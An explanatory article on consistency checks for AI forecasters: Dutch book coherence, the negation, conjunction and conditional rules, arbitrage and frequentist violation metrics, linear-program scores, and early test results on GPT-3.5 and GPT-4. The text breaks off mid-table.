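# Probabilistic coherence checks on AI forecasters, and when an apparent violation is justified

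## What coherence requires, and what a consistency check assumes

A consistency check tests a forecaster without using the outcomes of the events being forecast. A forecaster is any person or system that gives each question a probability between 0 and 1. The tester asks two or more logically related questions, such as whether a bill will pass and whether it will fail, and checks whether the answers obey the rule that links them. The forecaster's probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. The mathematics dates from the 1930s, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, because these models make forecasts that people have trouble grading.

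Forecasts are hard to check partly because some outcomes are decades away. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream on which he and a product director asked Autocast, a tool that will forecast almost any question, whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Nobody can score that forecast for more than seventy years. Expert judgment could substitute for the missing outcome if experts clearly knew better than the machine, but we can no longer safely assume they do.

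### Where AI forecasters stand

By late 2026 AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that settle within months. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ongoing benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off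 events, so forecasters can rely less on looking up base rates.

An AI won the forecasting platform Metaculus's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, though the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. A separate Metaculus series, FutureEval, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points, which on a yes-or-no question means giving about 18% less probability to the true outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 0.26 points per question, equivalent to about 0.3% less probability and well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten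 professionals still outscored every individual bot.

*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI and human forecasters are about equal. It objects that ForecastBench compares AI forecasters that keep improving with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The Institute concedes that its extrapolation from that exercise becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026. The objection is weaker against FutureEval, which compares people and bots season by season and also ended close to a tie.

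These contests don't test long-range forecasts. The Metaculus Cup spans four months, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that neither scientists nor gamblers want to wait fifty years for a result. Skill on single questions also has not made AI forecasters coherent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that compete with human experts but still break the axioms of probability across related questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, also lists misapplied probability among the flaws of current agents.

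### Resolution and the Brier score

Once the outcome is known, grading a forecast is simple. Every serious forecasting question comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it as yes, no or void, where void means that the organizer cancels the question without a yes or no. A typical question on Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026.

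The scorer codes yes as 1 and no as 0, subtracts that outcome from the forecast, squares the difference and averages over all the questions. The result is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast on question i, oᵢ is the outcome and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25.

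The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested older Claude models on resolved prediction-market questions, without access to search. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the more recent questions. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of yes answers, which ignores the content of the questions, scored about 0.216. The models' forecasts therefore contained some information about the outcomes, but less than comparing 0.19 with 0.25 might suggest.

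### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a way to find mistakes before any outcome is known. Take a model f and some inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, whose true answers nobody knows. Suppose a person can verify that the inputs stand in some relation P, and that whenever P holds, the true answers must stand in some relation Q. Then the model's outputs should satisfy the same rule:

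P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If P holds and the outputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong. Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, when they don't know what a program should return but do know how its results on two runs should relate.

One example from the literature is the 2026 World Cup. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament. Argentina cannot win without getting through the group stage, so the model must give at least 50% to that as well. P is the fact that winning requires getting through the group stage, and Q is the rule that the probability of winning cannot exceed the probability of getting through. A model that answered 50% for winning and 40% for getting through would have failed this check in 2023, three years before the tournament.

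Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final, as PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026) reported, so "wins the tournament" resolves no and "survives the group stage" resolves yes. These outcomes don't show which of the two numbers was wrong, because a team with a real 50% chance loses half the time. The true probability behind a single forecast usually can't be observed, so the check shows only that no single probability distribution is consistent with both numbers.

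Consistency checks can find errors even in a system that plays chess far better than people. When a player has only one legal move, the position should have the same value before and after it, because the player has no choice. Fluri and colleagues ran this test on Leela Chess Zero over 400,000 positions. On the engine's scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the two valuations differed by more than 0.25 in about 0.05% of cases, or some 200 positions. In each of these, a novice could see that at least one valuation was wrong.

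The paper mainly uses "hard" rules, which hold without exception. This trades completeness for soundness, since such rules miss many bugs but each violation should be a real one. A violation is real only if P implies Q for the questions as the tester wrote and asked them.

### De Finetti's theorem and the Dutch book

The general form of Q for probabilities comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives a modern statement of it. The forecaster assigns a probability p(Eᵢ) to each event in a finite list E₁, …, Eₙ, and is treated as willing to buy or sell a bet on each event at that price. A trader who places a stake bᵢ on an event gains bᵢ × (1 − p(Eᵢ)) if it happens and loses bᵢ × p(Eᵢ) if it does not. A negative stake means the trader sells the bet instead of buying it. A Dutch book is a set of stakes that leaves the forecaster with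 a loss whatever happens.

De Finetti proved that the following two statements are equivalent:

- No Dutch book exists against the forecaster's probabilities.
- Some probability measure, covering all the listed events and their combinations, agrees with every one of the forecaster's numbers.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.60 to Smith winning an election and 0.60 to Jones winning it, although they cannot both win. A trader sells the forecaster a ticket on each candidate that pays 1 if that candidate wins. The forecaster's probabilities make 0.60 a fair price for each ticket, so the trader collects 1.20. At most one ticket pays out, so the trader keeps at least 0.20, or the full 1.20 if a third candidate wins.

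An arbitrage metric uses the size of the guaranteed profit to measure how incoherent the forecasts are. Andrews divides the profit by the total stake, which here gives 0.20 / 2 = 0.10. Andrews also notes that linear programming, a standard method, finds the trader's best set of bets from the stated probabilities and the logical relations among the events. A score of zero means the forecasts are fully coherent, so no other coherence check on the same answers would find a violation. A single check on a single pair is a much weaker test because it covers only one consequence of the theorem.

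If the prices are instead 0.30 each and Smith and Jones are the only possible winners, the trader can buy both tickets for 0.60 and is certain to collect 1. If a third candidate is running, the trader can lose the whole 0.60, and the forecasts are coherent with a 40% chance for the third candidate. Whether the same two forecasts are coherent therefore depends on whether anyone else can win the election.

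Coherence is also different from accuracy. A forecaster who says 0.9 for an event and 0.1 for its negation is coherent, but if the event doesn't happen, the average squared error is 0.81. One who says 0.2 and 0.7 is incoherent, but the error is only 0.065. (For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, but many other coherent sets do worse.) Astral Codex Ten describes a real case. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open math problems, within the year. AI did solve one. Forecasts of 5% for yes and 95% for no would have passed any negation check. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but the blog presents it as one of a series of forecasts that underestimated AI progress, and coherence does not prevent a shared mistake of that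 kind.

### Five assumptions behind every check

A trader's profit is certain only if the tickets pay out as the trader believes and both prices are available at the same time. A tester who calls a violation an error relies on five similar conditions.

1. *The questions cover every way things can turn out.* Rules that require probabilities to add up to 1 apply only to an exhaustive list, one on which some outcome must occur. "Home team wins" at 0.45 and "away team wins" at 0.30 leave 0.25 for a draw. Voiding is an easier outcome to forget. In its spring 2026 tournament Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, about 9%. A forecaster who gives the chance that a question will resolve yes and the chance that it will resolve no, and who takes cancellation seriously, should let the two sum to less than 1.

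2. *The rules and deadlines of the questions give them the logical relation that the tester has in mind.* Fluri and colleagues offer a pair of paraphrases that should receive the same answer. One asks whether the Cavendish variety's share of world banana exports will fall below 50% "by 2035", and the other whether this will happen "before 2035". Many readers would take them as the same question. But some people read "by 2035" as including the year 2035 itself, and on that reading the first question allows an extra twelve months and deserves a slightly higher probability. The authors checked their paraphrases by hand and admit that some unsound ones may have slipped through.

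3. *All the answers rest on the same information.* Coherence is a property of one state of knowledge. Yet testers typically put each question to a forecasting system separately, and a system that searches the web may then find different articles each time. Metaculus's spring tournament opened one question every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half, so a bot could never answer two of them at the same moment. News can break in between. Andrews adds a related condition for language models, which will answer in whatever role the prompt assigns: the tester should keep to one role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear why a model's answers in two different roles should agree. Even chess has a mild version of this problem. An engine's valuation should hardly change after it plays its own recommended move, but the game is then one move nearer its end and a little less uncertain,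 and Fluri and colleagues do not count the small differences that result as failures.

4. *Each answer is the probability that the rule is about.* Conditional questions are the usual place for this to go wrong. Suppose a tester asks in 2025 how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the economy might already be bad, and might be the reason they win, so the conditional probability can be high even if their victory does the economy no harm. Say the forecaster gives 0.50 to a Democratic win and 0.30 to a win together with a bad economy. The rules of probability then require a conditional probability of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. A forecaster who takes the question to be about the effect of electing Democrats might reasonably answer 0.40. It fails the check, having given a sensible answer to another question.

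5. *Giving the forecast does not change the event.* A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Fluri and colleagues write that their framework does not suit them as it stands, because it puts related questions to separate copies of a model in parallel. They suggest looking at fixed points instead, meaning forecasts that are still accurate once people have reacted to them. There may be several. If announcing 0.90 frightens depositors enough to make 0.90 correct, while announcing 0.05 keeps them calm enough to make 0.05 correct, two copies of one forecaster could give these two answers to the same question, and either would be accurate if it were the one announced.

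Andrews proposes starting from a complete list of elementary outcomes, such as every combination of rain or no rain in Boston and New York, and building each question from those outcomes. The logical relations between questions are then known by construction, which avoids most problems with coverage and wording. This method doesn't address what the forecaster has read, how it interprets an "if", or who acts on its answer.

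### Justified violations, tolerable incoherence and plain error

A violation is any set of forecasts that breaks the rule of a check, whether or not the forecaster is at fault. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.50 to Argentina winning the World Cup and 0.45 to Argentina surviving the group stage. These forecasts could have come about in at least three different ways.

In one case, the tester asked about the group stage on Monday, when the team's best player was injured, and about the title on Friday, after doctors had cleared him to play. Both answers may have been right when the model gave them, but the check wrongly assumed that they drew on the same news. A violation is justified when the check assumes something false about the questions or how they were asked, so that every answer can be correct. The remedy is to repair the check and ask again.

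In another case, the model saw the same news both times, but its answers vary by several points between runs, and this time the variation happened to put them in the wrong order. The answers are still incoherent, because no single probability distribution fits both. Whether that matters depends on the size of the violation and on what the forecasts are for. A five-point violation may be harmless to a newspaper reader but could cost a bookmaker money. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging several answers reduces this kind of noise, but they would not trust a model for high-stakes use if randomness alone often made it inconsistent. When they asked their models the same question four times, chance variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found.

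Limited reasoning can also produce incoherence that a user may decide to accept. Perfect coherence requires a forecaster to notice every logical connection among its questions, and some connections are as hard to find as a mathematical proof. Andrews mentions work by Garrabrant and colleagues on assigning probabilities to logical statements, which uses a related but more forgiving standard. It requires that no computable trading strategy can earn unlimited profits against the forecaster, but it allows the forecaster to lose some money.

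In the last history, the model had the same information both times and its answers hardly varied, but its forecasts did not account for the fact that a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament. This is plainly an error, because the connection was easy to see and every assumption behind the check held. Averaging more runs would only reproduce the mistake more precisely.

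## How the negation, conjunction and conditional checks work

The World Cup check used the rule that a team's chance of winning the tournament cannot exceed its chance of getting through the group stage. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues collected ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025) and built a program that writes questions based on them, puts the questions to a model and scores the answers. Other researchers have since reused the rules. For instance, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model's scores on all ten before and after training.

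In the table, F(P) is the forecaster's probability that question P resolves yes. The conditional question "Q given P" asks whether Q resolves yes if P does, and it is void if P resolves no.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase (P and Q mean the same) | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence (P implies Q) | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
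| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Chained conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

### Negation and conjunction

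The paper's example of a negation check is a model that gives 0.5 to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 0.7 to "Will someone other than Trump be elected US president?" The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. The second answer also implies a probability of 0.3 for Trump, which conflicts with the 0.5 the model gave directly. A negation check can therefore be seen as a paraphrase check, because it compares two estimates of the same probability.

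The conjunction check allows a range of probabilities. One of the paper's example questions asks whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management and Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy, both before January 1, 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives the American law 0.5 and the Canadian policy 0.7. Both together cannot be likelier than the American law alone, so the answer to the combined question can be at most 0.5. The law has a 0.5 chance of failing and the policy has a 0.3 chance, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.8, and the answer to the combined question must be at least 0.2.

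Any probability from 0.2 to 0.5 that both countries act passes the check, because the separate forecasts don't determine how the events are related. The right answer is 0.5 if Canada is sure to act whenever the United States does, 0.35 if the two events are independent, and 0.2 if at least one of the countries is sure to act.

The "or" rule works the same way. The chance that at least one country acts must be at least 0.7, the larger of the two forecasts, and here the upper limit is 1. A forecaster could answer 0.25 for "both" and 0.75 for "at least one" and pass each check separately, but still fail the and-or rule. That rule is an equality among all four answers, so "both" and "at least one" must add up to 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, and here they add up to 1.0. The "but" rule is also an equality. The chance of "at least one" must equal the chance of the American law plus the chance of the Canadian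 policy without the American law. If those are 0.5 and 0.3, "at least one" must be 0.8.

A consequence check requires a pair of questions in which a yes to one implies a yes to the other. Paleka and colleagues give the example of two questions about an epidemic of meningococcal disease in 2025. One defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks, and the other as more than 10. Any outbreak that meets the first definition also meets the second, so a forecaster who gives the stricter question a probability of 0.08 must give the looser one at least 0.08.

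### Conditional probabilities

Under the conditional rule, the probability that two events both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. In the election example from the previous section, the forecaster gave 0.50 to a Democratic win and 0.40 to a bad economy given a win. The probability of both should therefore be 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, but the forecaster gave 0.30.

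The chained conditional check adds a third event. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to a Democratic win, 0.6 to a bad economy given the win, and 0.5 to an interest-rate cut given both, then to be coherent it must give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 to all three happening.

Expected evidence is the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster would hold after learning the answer to another question, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the paper's example, the main question is whether the global space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the other question is who will win the House of Representatives in 2026. Suppose the forecaster gives the Democrats a 0.6 chance of winning the House, and gives the revenue target 0.10 if they win and 0.15 if they don't. The unconditional forecast must then be 0.10 × 0.6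 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.12. A forecast of 0.20 would break the rule whatever chance the forecaster gave the Democrats, because any weighted average of 0.10 and 0.15 lies between those two numbers.

Paleka and colleagues left out a separate check on how forecasters update on evidence because these three rules already cover it. They also describe two checks that a tester could add. In the first, the tester asks for the probabilities of two events, separately asks which event is more likely, and compares the answers. In the second, the tester asks for forecasts, at several future dates, of a quantity that can only move in one direction, such as a world record, and looks for forecasts that move in the other direction.

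### How the program builds its questions

The program begins with base questions, each with a title, a body containing the resolution criteria, and a resolution date. Paleka and colleagues took some from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. More than 500 of those had resolved between May and mid-August 2024, and 242 passed a quality filter. A language model wrote 2,621 more from news articles of July and August 2024. Most news is about things that happened, so questions drawn directly from it would nearly all resolve yes. To balance them, the model changed details, for example turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about a Ford upgrade in the United States.

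The researchers needed the outcomes of these questions only to compare consistency with accuracy. Consistency scores don't depend on outcomes, so the researchers could also build 3,000 checks, 300 for each rule, from 900 invented questions that resolve by 2028.

Next, GPT-4o turns base questions into related ones. A negation needs only one base question, but a conjunction needs two, and most pairs make odd conjunctions. The paper's example is whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. A model therefore rates how sensible each combination is, from 0 to 10. Its instructions include a Trump victory and strong economic growth as an example of a sensible pair, and a Trump victory and a new deadlift record as an example of a pair not worth combining. The program keeps the 200 highest-rated combinations out of 2,000 candidates for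 each check.

The combined question has to make sense on its own, because the forecaster will not see the originals. Under the instructions for writing an "or" question, the model should keep every relevant detail from both sets of resolution criteria and avoid the wording "Will P happen or will Q happen?", which sounds like a request to pick one. "Will either of the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?" is safer. The program works out the new resolution date by rule, such as taking the later of the two original dates.

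Paleka and colleagues considered a simpler design, printing both original questions and stating the logical operation between them. They decided against it partly because such an unnatural format might make models behave differently. Natural wording requires a model to merge two sets of resolution criteria without changing what they mean, which the authors call difficult.

Another model call then rejects sets of questions that lack the intended relation. The instructions for consequence checks give an example of an easy mistake, which is to infer that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents in 2050 if at least half the world's population lives there. That would follow if the world then had 8 billion people, but nobody knows that it will, so the verifier should reject the pair. It should also reject pairs in which the second question is just a vaguer version of the first.

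Finally, the program sends the forecaster each question in a separate query and scores the answers together. Some models had to answer with only a number. Others reasoned first, and a smaller model extracted the probability from their text. Most models answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each rule.

### Deriving the arbitrage metric

A trader's guaranteed profit can measure incoherence only if something limits that profit. If the forecaster sold any number of tickets at a fixed price, the trader could repeat a winning trade forever and make unlimited profit from even a tiny violation.

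Paleka and colleagues limit the profit by treating the forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a question's price from p₀ to p₁ makes log p₁ − log p₀ dollars if it resolves yes and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) dollars if it resolves no, where log is the natural logarithm. For example, moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns about 18 cents on a yes and loses about 22 cents on a no. The arbitrage metric, V, is the largest profit a trader can guarantee against this dealer.

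For negation, write a for F(P) and b for F(not P). The trader moves the price of P to some value p and the price of "not P" to 1 − p, so that the new prices are coherent. If P happens, the profit from the two questions together is

log(p / a) + log(p / (1 − b)).

If P does not happen, the profit is

log((1 − p) / (1 − a)) + log((1 − p) / b).

Raising p increases the first expression and decreases the second. The trader, who cares about the worse of the two, does best where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

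p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b),

and putting that value of p back into either expression gives the score:

V = −2 log( √(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(not P)) ).

When the forecasts add up to 1, the two square roots also add up to 1, and V is zero. If the forecasts are 0.5 for P and 0.6 for "not P", the square roots are √0.2 ≈ 0.4472 and √0.3 ≈ 0.5477, which add up to 0.9949, so V ≈ 0.0102. The trader makes this profit of about one cent, whether or not P happens, by lowering the price of P from 0.50 to about 0.45 and the price of "not P" from 0.60 to about 0.55. If P happens, the trader loses 10.7 cents on the first trade and makes 11.7 cents on the second. If P doesn't happen, the trader makes 9.6 cents on the first trade and loses 8.6 cents on the second.

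Paleka and colleagues use that cent as their threshold, flagging a set of forecasts under any of the ten rules when V is at least 0.01. They chose this value to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. They need a threshold because they don't want to discard an election model for giving 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Small violations score very low because cutting the excess over 100% to a tenth cuts the score to a hundredth. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51, for example, score about 0.0001.

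The formula for paraphrases is the same, with F(Q) in place of 1 − F(not P). If a model gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two versions of one question, the trader moves both prices to 0.555 and makes 0.095. The new price is the average of the two forecasts on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches distances near 0 and 1.

Most of the other rules lead to equations too complicated to solve by hand. For those, the program gradually changes all the prices, keeping the trader's profit equal in every possible outcome, until the prices are coherent and the trader can gain nothing more.

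### What happens to a void conditional

A conditional question adds an outcome in which one of the bets is void. If the Democrats lose, nobody can say whether the economy would have been bad if they had won, so the metric gives any trade on that question a profit of zero. Any profit the trader makes in that outcome has to come from the other two questions.

In the election example, the trader moves the price of a Democratic win from 0.50 to 0.529, the price of a bad economy given a win from 0.40 to 0.466, and the price of both together from 0.30 to 0.247, which is the product of the other two new prices. The table gives the trader's profit on each question in dollars.

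| Outcome | Democratic win | Bad economy given a win | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats win, bad economy | +0.0566 | +0.1529 | −0.1960 | +0.0135 |
| Democrats win, no bad economy | +0.0566 | −0.1166 | +0.0735 | +0.0135 |
| Democrats lose | −0.0600 | 0 (void) | +0.0735 | +0.0135 |

The score of 0.0135 is above the threshold, so the program would flag this forecaster. Solving the three profit equations in general gives a closed form:

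V = −2 log( √(F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(P and Q)) + √((1 − F(P) × F(Q given P)) × (1 − F(P and Q))) ).

This is the paraphrase formula again. It compares the product of two answers, here 0.20, with the direct answer, here 0.30, as estimates of the chance that both events happen. The two factors affect the score only through their product. A forecaster who gave the Democrats a 0.25 chance of winning, and a bad economy a 0.80 chance if they won, would get the same score of 0.0135, although the trader would move those two prices differently.

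### The frequentist metric

The second score that Paleka and colleagues compute measures how far noise could explain a violation. They imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world. For each question, it runs the simulator 400 times and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. This forecaster makes no errors of logic, but its answers still vary by chance. If an event has a true probability of 0.5, the reported share has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025.

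The model assumes a fresh batch of 400 worlds for every question. If the forecaster counted P and "not P" in the same batch, the two shares would add up to exactly 1. With separate batches the errors are independent, and the metric for negation divides the violation by the amount of variation that the two forecasts would lead one to expect:

v = |F(P) + F(not P) − 1| / √(F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(not P)(1 − F(not P)) + 0.001).

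The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model answers exactly 0 or 1. The program flags the pair if v exceeds 0.129, which is 2.58 × 0.05. The 2.58 is the number of standard deviations that covers 99% of a bell curve, and 0.05 is 1/√400. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.143 and fail. Paleka and colleagues picked 400 simulated worlds so that the two metrics would start flagging violations at about the same size. With 10,000 simulated worlds, the threshold would fall to 0.026, and the program would flag a violation of two percentage points near the middle of the scale.

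The same reasoning gives a metric for each of the other rules. For an inequality, such as consequence, forecasts in the right order pass. If the order is wrong, the program tests whether noise could have reversed two equal probabilities. For the conditional rule, the metric is the gap between the product and the direct answer, divided by the expected variation in that gap. The election forecasts score 0.179, so this metric flags them as well.

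Paleka and colleagues chose the figure of 400 worlds to set how strict the checks are, and it doesn't measure how much a particular model's answers vary. A model that repeats itself almost word for word gets the same allowance as one whose answers swing by ten points. They left estimating each forecaster's real noise to future work. The allowance is also rather strict for conditional questions. A real simulator could estimate "Q given P" only from the worlds in which P happened. If P has a probability of 0.05, that is about 20 worlds in 400, but the formula allows no more error than if the estimate used all 400.

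### Testing every implication at once

Each of the ten rules applies to two to four answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test a whole collection of answers together. They ask models about a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 days. They split the scale at −1, 0 and 1 into four ranges, exactly one of which will contain the return. They then form every event that can be expressed by combining these ranges with "or" and "not", such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1". Excluding the impossible event and the certain one leaves 14 questions. The model answers each in an independent session, as it would if the questions came from different users.

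To find the best set of bets against the 14 answers, the researchers use a linear program, which maximizes a quantity subject to limits when everything involved is a weighted sum. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses a stake bᵢ on each event to solve

L = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

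Unlike the logarithmic market maker, this dealer never changes its prices, but the trader's bets may total no more than one unit. The inner part is the trader's profit in the worst outcome, and the limit on bets keeps it finite.

In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, yet their probabilities add up to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the trader keeps a third of the difference in price, about 0.0111.

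Raising each of the two smaller forecasts by this same number, 0.0111, and lowering the larger one by 0.0111 makes the three agree. In general, L is the smallest d such that moving each answer by at most d can make the whole set coherent. If such a coherent set exists, nobody can make a sure profit at its prices, by de Finetti's theorem. Shifting each price by at most d changes the profit on one unit of stakes by at most d, so the guaranteed profit at the original prices cannot exceed d. Some set of bets does guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such d, by the minimax theorem of game theory. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits the equivalence to earlier work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

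Treating L as a distance also shows how much of it could come from rounding. Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places, so rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005 and can't by itself produce a score above that. A coherent forecaster that rounded to whole percentages could score as much as 0.005. The linear program has no other tolerance for noise.

### What each measure catches and misses

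The three measures can rank the same violations differently. The next table applies their formulas to four pairs of forecasts for an event and its negation.

| F(P) and F(not P) | Arbitrage metric (flag at 0.01) | Frequentist metric (flag above 0.129) | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
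| 0.01 and 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.135 | 0.015 |

The linear program gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its negation the same score as 0.89 and 0.01, because both pairs add up to a total that is 0.10 away from 1. Paleka and colleagues object to linear scores for this reason. A forecast of 0.89 for an event implies 0.11 for its negation, which is eleven times the stated 0.01, and that difference would matter a great deal to someone insuring against the negation. Both of their metrics score the second pair as the worse violation, and near 0 and 1 they flag a gap of only 0.03. If a model gives 0 to both an event and its negation, the arbitrage metric is infinite.

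The linear program is easier to interpret for a reader who only wants to know how many percentage points the answers would have to move.

The conditional check becomes much less sensitive when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.02 to a war, 0.90 to a doubling of the oil price given a war, and 0.005 to both a war and a doubling. The first and last answers imply that the probability of a doubling given a war is 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25, far below 0.90. Yet the arbitrage metric is only 0.004 and the frequentist metric 0.088, both well below their thresholds. The trader must profit even if there is no war, and in that case the bet on the conditional question is void. A check based on guaranteed profit therefore gives a low score to a contradiction that would be serious for someone planning for a war.

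Andrews and Sarkar's program compares only unconditional forecasts. The tester could add bets that become void when a condition fails, and the program would still be linear. But it would then weight an error in a conditional answer by the probability of the condition, so it would miss the same problem.

Checking one rule at a time leaves other gaps. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes the consequence, "and", "or" and and-or checks (see the first table in this section). But it fails the conditional rules with a score of 0.069, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It also fails the "but" rule. On Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions it would score 0.25, because four ranges at 0.5 each add up to 2.

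Some errors don't show up in any pair of answers. If three candidates are running for one seat and a forecaster gives each of them 0.4, every pair adds up to 0.8, which is possible, but the total is 1.2, which exceeds the maximum of 1. None of the ten rules compares three rival outcomes, but the linear program would give this forecaster a score of 0.067, the adjustment needed to bring each candidate down to one third. More generally, according to Dragonevskiy, raising the number of answers a tester may compare at once never reduces the worst violation the tester can find. When the tester may compare the full set, that violation equals the linear program's score.

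Andrews and Sarkar note that adding questions to a collection can never lower its score. A model's score may rise from 0.01 on 14 questions to 0.02 on 50 only because the larger collection gives its forecasts more ways to contradict each other. The linear program also reports only the adjustment that the whole set needs, and unrelated errors don't add up. When Andrews and Sarkar combine the questions about two stocks without adding any that link them, the joint score is the larger of the two separate scores. Paleka and colleagues instead add up the trader's profits across questions, so many small errors can outweigh one big one under their metric.

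A complete check can take a lot of computation because the linear program needs a list of every possible outcome. That list is short for one stock on one day but grows to 256 outcomes over four days. Twenty logically independent yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and thirty have more than a billion. Checking whether an arbitrary collection of forecasts is coherent is NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy notes, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the collection grows. Checks on two or three answers at a time still take little computation, however many questions there are.

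## What the checks have found in language models

Researchers have run consistency checks on language models since 2023, and every study so far has found violations. The violation rate depends on the model, the rule being tested and, heavily, on how the tester asks the questions. A model that gives contradictory forecasts when asked related questions one at a time may give almost perfectly coherent ones when asked them together.

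### Early results

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023, with 380 sets of questions for four checks. The first two checks were negation and paraphrase. The third used quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The fourth used Bayes' rule, which says that P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both products are the probability that A and B both happen. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The table shows the share of strong violations.

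| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
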